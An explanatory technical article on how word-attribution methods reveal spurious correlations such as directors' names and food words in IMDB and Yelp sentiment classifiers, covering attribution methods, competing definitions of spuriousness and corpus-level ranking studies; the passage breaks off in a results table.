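# Spurious correlations in IMDB and Yelp sentiment classifiers, as shown by word attribution

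## The two review datasets and how word attribution works

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, usually into positive and negative. Researchers train a classifier on labelled texts, then measure its accuracy, the share of unseen texts it labels correctly. Two collections of online reviews have long been standard tests. IMDB contains film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, and Yelp polarity contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses from Yelp. Classifiers score well on both, but accuracy does not show which words they relied on. A classifier may label a review correctly because of the word "terrible", which expresses the reviewer's opinion, or because of a director's name that happens to appear mostly in favourable reviews.

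The director's name would be a spurious correlation, which is an association between the label and a feature of the text that is not part of what makes the review positive or negative (researchers dispute the exact definition). An artefact is a spurious correlation that comes from how somebody collected or sampled the data. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model actually uses. Researchers often look for shortcuts with word attribution, a family of methods that score each word of an input by its contribution to the model's prediction.

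### Where the reviews and their labels come from

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, built the IMDB dataset because they had found a fault in an older, widely used collection of 2,000 film reviews, published by Pang and Lee in 2004. They found that 1,299 of the 2,000 reviews shared a film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had the same label on every review. The older collection is divided into ten fixed parts, each used in turn as the test set. For roughly half the reviews in a test part, the training parts contained a review of the same film with the same label. A classifier could therefore do well by memorising characters' names.

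The new collection has 50,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative, with at most 30 reviews of any one film. Maas and colleagues split it into training and test sets of 25,000 reviews each, with no film in both. They said they wanted to limit reliance on "idiosyncratic word–class associations", so spurious correlations were already a concern when the dataset was made. *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a copy of the release notes on the dataset and model sharing site Hugging Face, explains that the number of reviews per film was capped because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings.

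The precaution works for words that belong to a single film but does much less for words that several films share. Steven Spielberg has made dozens of films, so some can be in the training set and others in the test set, and his name can then help a classifier in both. The same is true of actors and genres. The cap of 30 reviews per film also doesn't remove the influence of single films on rarer names. A set of 25,000 reviews could cover as few as 834 films, and 30 reviews of one film could easily supply most of the mentions of a little-known director.

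IMDB users rate films from 1 to 10. Maas and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or lower as negative and 7 or higher as positive, and left out the 5s and 6s. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) reports an average review length of about 230 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Yelp polarity is larger than the IMDB dataset and has fewer documented safeguards. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) introduced it in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* because they needed large datasets to test networks that read text character by character. From the 1,569,264 reviews in the 2015 Yelp Dataset Challenge, they took 280,000 training reviews and 19,000 test reviews for each of the two labels, for totals of 560,000 and 38,000. Their description doesn't mention limiting the number of reviews per business or keeping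 the businesses in the training and test sets separate. Reviews of the same restaurant can therefore presumably appear in both sets, whereas Maas and colleagues prevented this overlap for films. The average review has 153 words, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016).

The two-label Yelp dataset almost certainly counts one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and leaves out three-star reviews. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, instead described the positive class as "3 and 4 positive", which doesn't account for five-star reviews. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, repeats their wording, and *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business Reviews* (2017) describes them as "dropping 5 star reviews". In *Fix definition of positive/negative*, a Hugging Face user, Davidg707, checked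 the data by matching the two-label test reviews to the same texts in a version labelled with one to five stars, which Zhang and colleagues had also built. Every matched negative review had one or two stars, and every matched positive review had four or five. The check covers only test reviews that occur in both versions.

In both datasets, the label comes from the reviewer's own star rating, not from an annotator's judgment of what the text expresses. The text may be mostly praise despite a low score, or it may state the score outright. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to predict star ratings, which people interpret as sentiment, and it can use anything in the text that helps, including a director's name. Because the middle ratings are missing, accuracy on either test set measures performance on reviews whose writers had fairly clear opinions.

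Individual words are enough to classify most IMDB and Yelp reviews correctly, so they are a sensible place to start looking for shortcuts. In 2011, Maas and colleagues reached about 88% accuracy on IMDB with a classifier that used only which words occur in a review. On Yelp in 2015, Zhang and colleagues had an error rate of 7.76% with counts of single words and 4.36% when they added phrases of up to five words. Neural networks later did better, with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB for the model that Ross and colleagues trained in 2020, but the simpler classifiers had left little room for improvement.

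### A worked example

A bag-of-words model ignores word order. It counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs in a review, multiplies each count by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is the count of word j, wⱼ is its weight, and b is a constant, which can be zero here. A total above zero means "positive" and one below zero means "negative".

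Suppose the model scores the review "This Spielberg film was disappointing" using invented weights of +1.2 for "Spielberg", −0.9 for "disappointing", and 0 for the other three words. The total is 1.2 − 0.9 = +0.3, so the model predicts a positive review. If it turns totals into probabilities with the usual logistic function, it gives the review a 57% chance of being positive.

Attribution for such a model is the list of products wⱼxⱼ: +1.2 for "Spielberg", −0.9 for "disappointing", and zero for every other word. The genuine word, the one that expresses the sentiment, pushed the total in the right direction, but the name outweighed it. Someone who saw only the wrong prediction might guess instead that the model had never learned what "disappointing" means. Removing the name lowers the total to −0.9 and the probability of "positive" to 29%, which flips the prediction.

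The problem is harder to notice when the prediction is correct, because the review then counts as a success in the accuracy score. If "wonderful" replaces "disappointing", with an equally invented weight of +0.9, the total becomes +2.1. The model is now right, but the name still contributes more than half of the total.

### Scores for neural networks

A neural network turns each word into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and passes the embeddings through layers in which words change one another's effect, so that "not" can reverse "good". It therefore has no single weight per word. The attribution methods for such networks are all designed to estimate something like the products in the Spielberg example, one review at a time.

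**Gradient norm.** The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding changes slightly. It has as many numbers as the embedding does, so somebody has to boil it down to one. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list the common ways of doing so, among them the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) and the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). With F for the model's output and xᵢ for the embedding of word i:

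scoreᵢ = ‖∂F/∂xᵢ‖

This measures sensitivity. It is never negative, so it cannot separate words that supported the prediction from words that opposed it. In the Spielberg example it would give 1.2 and 0.9. It is still informative. Ross and colleagues built a system that rewrites a review until a classifier changes its prediction, and used the L1 norm to choose which words to replace. On IMDB, the system changed 17.3% of a review's words on average, compared with 25.7% when it chose the words at random.

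**Gradient times input.** Multiplying the gradient by the embedding itself, number by number, and adding up the products restores the sign:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

For a bag-of-words model, the gradient with respect to a count is the weight, so this gives back +1.2 and −0.9. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the method a reasonable starting point for deep networks, then shows where it fails. Its example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although only x could have raised the output. Something similar can happen in a review with twenty strongly negative words. The predicted probability that the review is negative is already close to 1, so a small change to any one of the words barely affects it, and each word gets a score near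 zero.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a repair. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move from the baseline to the real review in a straight line, collecting the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the review), and i stands for a single number in the input; the score of a word is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. Because the path starts far from the flat region, it picks up the part where the output was still rising. The scores also have a property called completeness. They add up to the change in output between the baseline and the review:

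Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If a model gives the baseline a 0.50 probability of being positive and the review 0.92, the word scores sum to 0.42. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check this total. They also applied the method to a classifier that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

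The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they concede that no real text produces such an input. Others use the embedding of a placeholder for a hidden or unknown word. The choice can change the scores, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows with the function x₁x₂, where both variables equal 1 and can stand for two words that matter only in combination. If both words are absent from the baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them ½. If the first word is already present in the baseline, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct for the same model and prediction, because each measures the change from a different baseline.

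**LIME.** This method, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the review, hides or deletes a random selection of words in each, records the model's output for every copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it is not. The fitted coefficients φᵢ are the scores. Sarpong and Commey point out that integrated gradients shares this linear form and differs only in how it arrives at the coefficients. Put another way, a list of word scores always describes a complicated network as if it were a little bag-of-words model, valid for one review. LIME has trouble of its own with long texts. A review of 230 tokens has far more possible deletions than anyone could try, and a copy with half its words missing resembles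 nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the copies may all stay within a flat region, in which case LIME misses what the plain gradient misses.

Many networks contain a mechanism called attention, which sets how much of each word's representation passes to the next stage of the calculation. The attention weights measure how the network mixes information at that one point. They can be mistaken for importance scores because they are positive, add up to one, and take no extra computation to obtain. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a word can also affect the output by other routes, such as the memory cell and the recurrent state in the recurrent networks of their day. Because the weights have no sign, they also don't show whether a word pushed the prediction toward positive or negative sentiment.

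On a bag-of-words model, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and LIME (fitted to the model's raw totals) all return the same numbers. On a deep network they can disagree sharply. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language network that Google released in 2018, on single sentences from film reviews. In one sentence, the token "eastwood" got the highest score from the L2 gradient norm, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the model of relying on names would find that some of these scores supported the suspicion and others contradicted it. Such disagreement is not limited to this example. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction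 was below 0.5. Experiments with planted words, whose importance is known in advance, can test which methods are faithful, in the sense that their scores reflect what the model used.

### From one review to a whole corpus

Researchers have to combine word scores from thousands of reviews to draw general conclusions about a classifier, because a high score for "Spielberg" in one review may not be typical. They can combine the scores in more than one way.

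A bag-of-words model gives each word one weight that applies everywhere. In a neural network, a word's score can vary between occurrences, so the scores have to be combined. Averaging them can push rare words to the top of the list, because a word that occurs once with a score of +2 ranks above a word that occurs in 400 reviews with +0.5 each time. Adding the scores favours common words and reverses that order, 200 to 2. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. A word that scores +0.4 in half of its reviews and −0.4 in the other half averages zero, although the model may depend on it in every one.

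In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) rank the words within each review, keep only the top ones, and count how often each word is kept across the corpus, instead of averaging scores. Ranking removes differences in scale between reviews. This helps with methods that satisfy completeness, because they spread a similar total over more words in a long review, so its individual scores tend to be smaller. For a word already identified as suspect, they use a simpler measure, the share of reviews in which it is among the five highest-scoring words.

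Other methods work on the whole corpus directly. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) presents one that builds on the completeness property. Sarpong and Commey describe another, SAGE, which estimates how much of a model's predictive performance over a dataset depends on each feature. This differs from a word's effect on individual predictions. A name that raises the sentiment score for good and bad films alike could have large attributions in individual reviews but contribute little to performance.

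### Data, model and method

The statement "IMDB classifiers rely on directors' names" combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the data contain a correlation between names and labels, that the model uses it, and that it appears in an attribution method's output.

We can check whether the data contain the correlation without a model, by counting whether clearly more than half of the training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. The IMDB release even includes a file with the expected star rating for each word in its vocabulary, which shows which words lean positive or negative. Counting alone can't show that the correlation is an artefact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues require an artefact to be present in the training data and absent from an ideal sample of the task we want a model to learn, and nobody has that ideal sample.

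A correlation in the data does not show that the model uses it, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues criticize statistics computed from the data alone for this reason. For example, reviews mentioning Spielberg might be mostly positive but also tend to contain "masterpiece" or "moving". A model can then rely entirely on those words and give the name no weight. The direct way to test this is to change only the name and see whether the output changes. The flip rate is the share of predictions, over many reviews, that change after a specified edit. Pezeshkpour and colleagues make such edits the last step of their procedure, after attribution has identified the candidates. Edits are not a perfect test, since a clumsy one may change a network's output merely because the edited text is unlike anything in the training data.

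With a bag-of-words model, the attribution method reports exactly what the model does, because the products wⱼxⱼ are the model's own calculation. With BERT, the two can differ, and the "eastwood" sentence is a case where this matters. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They relied instead on axioms, which are properties such as completeness that a sound method should have, and concluded that this approach rules out faults of the method.

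That conclusion was too strong. The axioms do exclude some errors, such as a zero score for the only word that changed. But both sets of scores for x₁x₂ satisfy completeness and still disagree, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Scores can also overstate or understate a word's influence. A high gradient norm for a name shows that the output is sensitive to small changes in its embedding, but not that the name decided the prediction. A low score doesn't rule out influence either, because when the model is already certain about a review, the gradient can be close to zero even for the words that made it certain.

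## When a word's link to sentiment counts as spurious

Someone would have to decide which words a network shouldn't rely on even if an attribution method measured its reliance on every word exactly. "Amazing" and "Spielberg" may both get high scores, but most people would object only to "Spielberg". It is hard to write a rule that explains this objection, and researchers have proposed several that classify ordinary words such as "amazing", "pizza", "Spielberg" and "horror" differently.

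In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, so that it comes from chance or from a third factor that affects both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term this way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and classed only 12 as causal in approach. The papers' complaints were that such correlations fail on new data (44% of papers), are irrelevant to the task (36%), do harm (28%), or are ones a person wouldn't use (18%). Some papers made more than one of these complaints, but a correlation can fit one without fitting another. For example, Spielberg's name is irrelevant to whether a reviewer liked a film, but it will keep predicting good reviews on new data as long as he makes films that people like.

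### Changing the word

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, pointed out that standard statistical learning cannot distinguish spurious associations from others, since any feature that predicts the label is useful. They called an association spurious if it results from confounding, such as a common cause, rather than a causal path between the feature and the label. The practical test is to change the feature and check whether the label still applies. Replacing "amazing" with "dreadful" in "an amazing film" makes the positive label wrong, while replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name leaves the label correct.

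"Horror" does not affect a review's sentiment label. Linear classifiers trained on IMDB reviews gave it a large negative weight and "romantic" a large positive one, but the people Kaushik and colleagues hired to reverse the sentiment of reviews changed neither word.

The Spielberg example comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). They count a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in labelling the sentence. They used 10,662 labelled sentences from film reviews rather than full IMDB reviews. In a bag-of-words classifier trained on these sentences, the name of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure". Two annotators labelled such words as spurious or genuine and agreed about 96% of the time.

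Wang and Culotta also tried to make the distinction automatically. For each sentence s containing a word w, they searched for the most similar context s* with a different word in its place, and averaged the difference between the labels (+1 or −1) over the N sentences:

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", was negative, which is evidence that "refreshing" is a genuine word. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both were positive. Many words had no close match, so Wang and Culotta gave this average and other measures, such as the similarity of the matched contexts, to a second classifier. Across four datasets, two of them on toxic comments, this classifier separated spurious from genuine words with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66 to 0.82,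 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People could evidently apply the definition much more reliably than the matching procedure.

The causal test is less clear for IMDB and Yelp than these examples suggest, because their labels come from star ratings the reviewers have already chosen. Deleting "amazing" from a review afterwards won't change its rating, so the test works only if we imagine a reader who labels the edited text. It also matters whether we change the word or the film's genre. Someone who dislikes horror films may give one a low rating because of its genre, in which case the genre is a cause of the label. The word "horror" still counts as spurious because the imagined reader judges the opinion the text expresses, and naming a genre doesn't express one.

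### Changing the sample

Pezeshkpour and colleagues count a correlation as an artefact if it would not appear in an ideal sample of the task. To approximate that sample, they suggest imagining expert annotators labelling texts drawn carefully from wherever the classifier will be used.

On this reading, "Spielberg" may well not be an artefact. If the classifier is meant for film reviews and audiences really do like his films, a careful sample of film reviews will show the same correlation. The same applies to "horror" if audiences tend to rate horror films lower, and to "pizza" if customers are usually pleased with it. "Amazing" would lean positive in any reasonable sample. An obscure director's name is more likely to be an artefact if nearly all its mentions come from reviews of one film, because a broader sample could easily weaken or reverse the correlation.

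We could instead stipulate that directors' names carry no information in the ideal sample. That gives the answer most people want for "Spielberg", but only because we decided beforehand that names shouldn't count. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) also illustrates a practical difficulty. Its score for spurious words ideally uses a model trained on unbiased data, but no such model exists for naturally occurring correlations, so the method uses the model trained on the suspect data instead.

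### Suspecting every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter rule that needs neither an ideal sample nor a causal judgment about each word. In a language-understanding task, they argue, no single feature should carry any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that

p(y | xᵢ) = ½

for every word xᵢ. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and count every departure from it as spurious.

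Their example is the word "amazing". They accept that it leans positive in a random collection of film reviews, but they attribute this to how often people choose the word in praise. A competent reader knows that it can also occur in negation, metaphor or sarcasm, and wouldn't judge a review by that one word. A test of language understanding should therefore require a model to consider how words combine.

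To show how correlations arise, Gardner and colleagues imagine somebody collecting reviews from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative review contains a particular word, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every 100 positive reviews with the word, 100(1 − r) negative ones survive, so the positive share is

p(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

Rejecting a third of the negative reviews is enough to raise the share of positive reviews from 50% to 60%. This is meant only to approximate the result, not to explain the psychology of how people build datasets. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 60%.

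They then need to tell a real departure from an accident of sampling. For a word with n occurrences and an observed positive share p̂, they compute a z-statistic, the distance between p̂ and the expected share p₀ in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If a word occurs in 400 reviews, 60% of them positive, and the expected share is 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.1/0.025 = 4. A word with the same 60% share in only 25 reviews would have a z of 1, which is unremarkable. Pointwise mutual information, an older measure, would rank the two words equally because in balanced data it depends only on the share.

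A z of 4 or more arises by chance about once in 32,000 tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. With that many tests, roughly one word would reach 4 by chance. To correct for this, they divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5. For a word that appears in 400 reviews to reach that threshold, about 62% of those reviews would have to be positive.

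In large datasets, by contrast, z can be high even when a correlation is too weak to matter, because z measures how sure we can be that the correlation exists, not how strong it is. If a word occurred in 40,000 Yelp training reviews, a positive share of only 51% would give z = 4.

The formula also treats occurrences as independent, which is doubtful for names in IMDB. Even with the cap on reviews per film, 400 reviews that mention an actor could come from as few as 14 films, and reviews of the same film tend to agree. In their SNLI analysis, Gardner and colleagues counted repeated uses of a word within one text separately, which would add to the dependence in long reviews. A z of 4 is probably better evidence of a link to sentiment for "amazing", which people use about many different films, than for "Spielberg".

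Weak correlations can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z-statistics than for those with the lowest. SNLI is not a sentiment task, and they acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in context.

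Gardner and colleagues applied the statistic to IMDB reviews that people had edited to change the sentiment. The share of positive reviews among those containing a given word departed from 50% about as much in the edited set as in the original. Every edit had reversed the label, so if 60% of the reviews containing a word were positive and the edits left the word in place, 40% would be positive afterwards. The share would return to 50% only if the two sets were pooled. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues derive that edited reviews are balanced by themselves if about half of the edits change the label.

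### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this rule gives all correlations the same status. In his example, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of reviews, "pizza" because the reviewers like pizza. We can easily imagine reviewers who don't like pizza, but hardly any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

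He distinguishes two properties that were conflated in the dispute. A word is informative if knowing that it occurs changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the label. Gardner and colleagues' rule concerns only informativeness, which we can measure by counting, whereas establishing invariance requires a causal account of how the text determines the label.

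Eisenstein shows that neither property settles the other with a small artificial language. Each sentence has a subject (the pizza or the sushi), a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. A number α sets how strongly the subject and the sentiment go together:

p(pizza, positive) = p(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4

p(pizza, negative) = p(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4

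The share of pizza sentences that are positive is then (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.2 it is 60%, so 400 pizza sentences would give "pizza" the same z of 4 as before. The word is therefore informative about the label, even though swapping pizza for sushi never changes a sentence's sentiment.

Suppose that writers express 90% of positive opinions directly ("was delicious") and the rest by negation ("wasn't disappointing"), and that they do the same with negative opinions ("was disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). Negation is then equally common under both labels and carries no information by itself. "Delicious", however, occurs in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. Writers would have to use negation exactly half the time to make both the verb ("was" or "wasn't") and the adjective uninformative. "Delicious" can therefore lean positive even if the reviews are collected without bias.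 Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to bias and priming.

In the perfectly balanced case, no single word predicts the label, but negating the verb or replacing the adjective with its opposite always flips the label. A word with z = 0 can therefore determine a sentence's sentiment.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, such as "pizza", "Spielberg" and "horror", but not "amazing". He writes that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the actors' identities. He also expects such correlations to be fragile, because α could easily change sign among other customers, whereas "delicious" would mislead a classifier in the same way only if its meaning changed. This approach requires somebody who knows enough about reviews to say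 which changes matter, and he thinks no meaningful definition can avoid that.

### Why sentiment is a hard case

Gardner and colleagues' assumption is most persuasive for sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends on both, so it is alarming if the word "cat" in one of them predicts the answer. Sentiment is different because some words express it directly. Simple word counts presumably succeed on IMDB mostly because of words like "amazing" and "terrible". Ranking IMDB words by z would mix these with the names and genres that researchers are looking for. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" makes sense if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, and consider it misleading only if the aim is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. People have trained classifiers on IMDB or Yelp with both aims.

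Removing all single-word correlations wouldn't guarantee understanding either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would prevent this, but the same problem recurs with longer combinations, and a dataset balanced for all of them leaves a model nothing to learn.

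They also doubt that complete balance is desirable, since readers need default meanings when the context doesn't settle the matter. But a default can mislead. They gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could come from a delighted or a disappointed viewer. The model was 99.99% confident that the sentence was positive, and three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They acknowledge that this is a single example, but it illustrates Gardner and colleagues' concern that a word with a genuine link to sentiment can mislead a model that ignores its context.

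Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe a word's link to sentiment with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with the opposite label would change that label to the one the word is linked to. "Titanic" generally scores near zero on both. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a model should use it, but only together with other words. They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and admit that this arguably makes every word somewhat spurious.

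Even in the easy cases, whether a word expresses sentiment can depend on context. Joshi and colleagues note that "Titanic" does express an opinion in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". "Spielberg" would do the same in "worthy of Spielberg". In a long review with plenty of other praise, replacing "amazing" will rarely change the label, so a strict yes-or-no test would make the word look as irrelevant as "Spielberg" usually is. For full reviews, we therefore have to ask whether a word shifts a reader's judgment at all, even if the label stays the same.

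### What an attribution study would have to show

An attribution study typically produces a list of high-scoring words. To show that one of them is a shortcut in the causal sense, researchers must also establish that changing the word changes the classifier's output, while readers agree that the sentiment stays the same. To meet Eisenstein's narrower definition, they also need a count showing that the word predicts the label in the data.

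Under Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition, showing that a correlation is spurious requires a second collection of reviews, closer to the intended use, in which the correlation disappears. Attributions from a model trained and tested on IMDB can't show this. If "Spielberg" correlates with praise wherever people review films, then a model that uses his name has learned something true about film reviews, even if we would prefer that it didn't use the name.

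Gardner and colleagues' statistic is enough to answer the question about the data, without attribution. Attribution can add evidence that a model uses a word regardless of context, but favourable reviews provide little of that evidence. We would expect "amazing" to score highly in "an amazing film" even if the model interpreted the phrase correctly. It would be stronger evidence if the model labelled "far from amazing" positive and "amazing" got the highest score.

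A model can also rely too heavily on a word that does affect sentiment. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) estimates a word's average effect on the label with the rest of the text held fixed, and trains the classifier to match it. By that standard, an attribution study would compare the model's reliance on a word with the word's estimated effect, which would be about zero for words like "Spielberg" but not for "amazing".

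In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) count a feature as spurious in the data if it changes the probability of the label. To test whether a classifier relies on the feature, they have a language model edit it out while preserving the meaning, then check whether the prediction shifts. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, they confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate features. On sentiment, where they used IMDB and a set of film-review sentences, they confirmed none. This is evidence that not every correlation in IMDB becomes a shortcut, but it reveals little about individual names, because a language model proposed the candidates from 5,000 training texts and the procedure drops features that occur too rarely, as most directors' names would.

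## Names, foods and other topic words found by ranking attributions over a corpus

The claim that sentiment classifiers rely on directors' names or foods rests largely on studies that rank words over a whole corpus. The highest-ranked words are a mixture of opinion words and other words, so the researchers then have to sort them. The most systematic attempt comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, who wanted to find shortcuts that nobody had suspected beforehand. (This is a different Wang from the one who worked with Culotta.)

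Their opening example is a sentence that calls Spielberg a great storyteller but says he disappointed the writer this time. A classifier labels it positive, and they blame his name. But the word "great" could also have caused the mistake, and they don't report what happens when another director's name replaces Spielberg's.

### From attention weights to a list of suspects

Wang and colleagues used BERT, which puts a special marker in front of every text and bases its classification on the marker's final embedding. For each word, they took the attention weight it receives in the calculation of this embedding, averaged over the model's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism). Attention weights are never negative, so the researchers multiplied each averaged weight by the probability of the predicted label and added a minus sign if that label was negative.

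The sign of a word's score comes from the model's prediction for the whole review. "Burgers" gets a positive score in every review that the model labels positive, even if the word pushed the prediction toward negative. A word's average score therefore depends partly on which reviews it appears in, not just on how the model uses it.

They averaged each word's scores over the corpus, divided by the total for the vocabulary and took the logarithm, which gives I′ₜ for a word t. Because averages push rare words up the list, they subtracted a penalty:

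Îₜ = I′ₜ − λ / log(1 + cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms and λ = 6, the penalty is about 1.0 for a word with 400 occurrences and 3.3 for a word with five. Since the scores are logarithms, the rarer word needs an average about ten times as high to reach the same rank. This keeps out words that score high by chance, but also the names of directors that appear in only a few reviews.

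The choice of λ matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe the method as not very sensitive to it. The top 50 words for λ = 8 and λ = 10 overlap by 92%, but those for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%.

The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what they did with words whose average has the opposite sign from the total. None of the top words they print, such as "terrific", "Awesome" and "Recommend", is plainly unfavourable, so the ranking may have missed words that lean negative, as Steven Seagal's name does in film reviews.

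To separate opinion words from possible shortcuts, they ran the same model on a second collection of reviews, rescaled both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. They expected "great" to score highly in any collection but "Spielberg" only in film reviews, so they treated words with large differences as possible shortcuts. They recognised that this method also flags opinion words that people use mainly about one kind of thing, such as "delicious" for restaurants and "ambitious" for films.

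They therefore replaced each suspect word with near-synonyms from word embeddings and two databases, and compared the model's accuracy before and after. They reasoned that replacing a genuine word should leave the accuracy roughly unchanged, while replacing a shortcut may cause errors because the model may depend on that exact word. They removed words from the list if replacing them made little difference.

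This test can miss a shortcut that covers a whole topic. A model that associates food in general with praise would treat "hamburgers" much like "burgers", so its accuracy would hardly change and the test would remove "burgers" from the list as a genuine word. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give the example of a model that has seen mostly favourable reviews of burgers and salsa, and then labels a complaint about a Thai steak positive. They also trained a small relative of BERT on shoe reviews and found that its embeddings for words about size, colour and style formed separate clusters. Such a model could easily extend what it has learned about one word to the rest of the topic.

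The synonym replacements are also hard to interpret. In a complaint about a bread container, Wang and colleagues replaced "bread" with "loaf", producing the phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and the prediction changed from negative to positive. In a favourable review of a remote control, they replaced "iPhone" with "ipod", a different product, and the prediction changed from positive to negative. A reader would still give both reviews their original labels, so the model is unstable. But the changes could come from the new words or the damaged grammar, so they don't show that "bread" or "iPhone" had supported the original predictions.

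### What the human raters confirmed

Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews of kitchen products, and SST-2, a standard set of 67,349 labelled sentences and fragments from film reviews. Human raters then judged whether the resulting words were shortcuts. The Yelp words they accepted include "bartenders", "patio", "burgers", "pancakes", "donuts", "staff" and "ambiance". The kitchen list consists mostly of brands, such as Cuisinart and Pyrex. The printed SST-2 list includes "recycled", "sitcom" and "longest", but no names of directors or actors.

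The share of words that the raters accepted rose with each stage of the procedure:

| Reviews | Words rated | Attention ranking only | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | top 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
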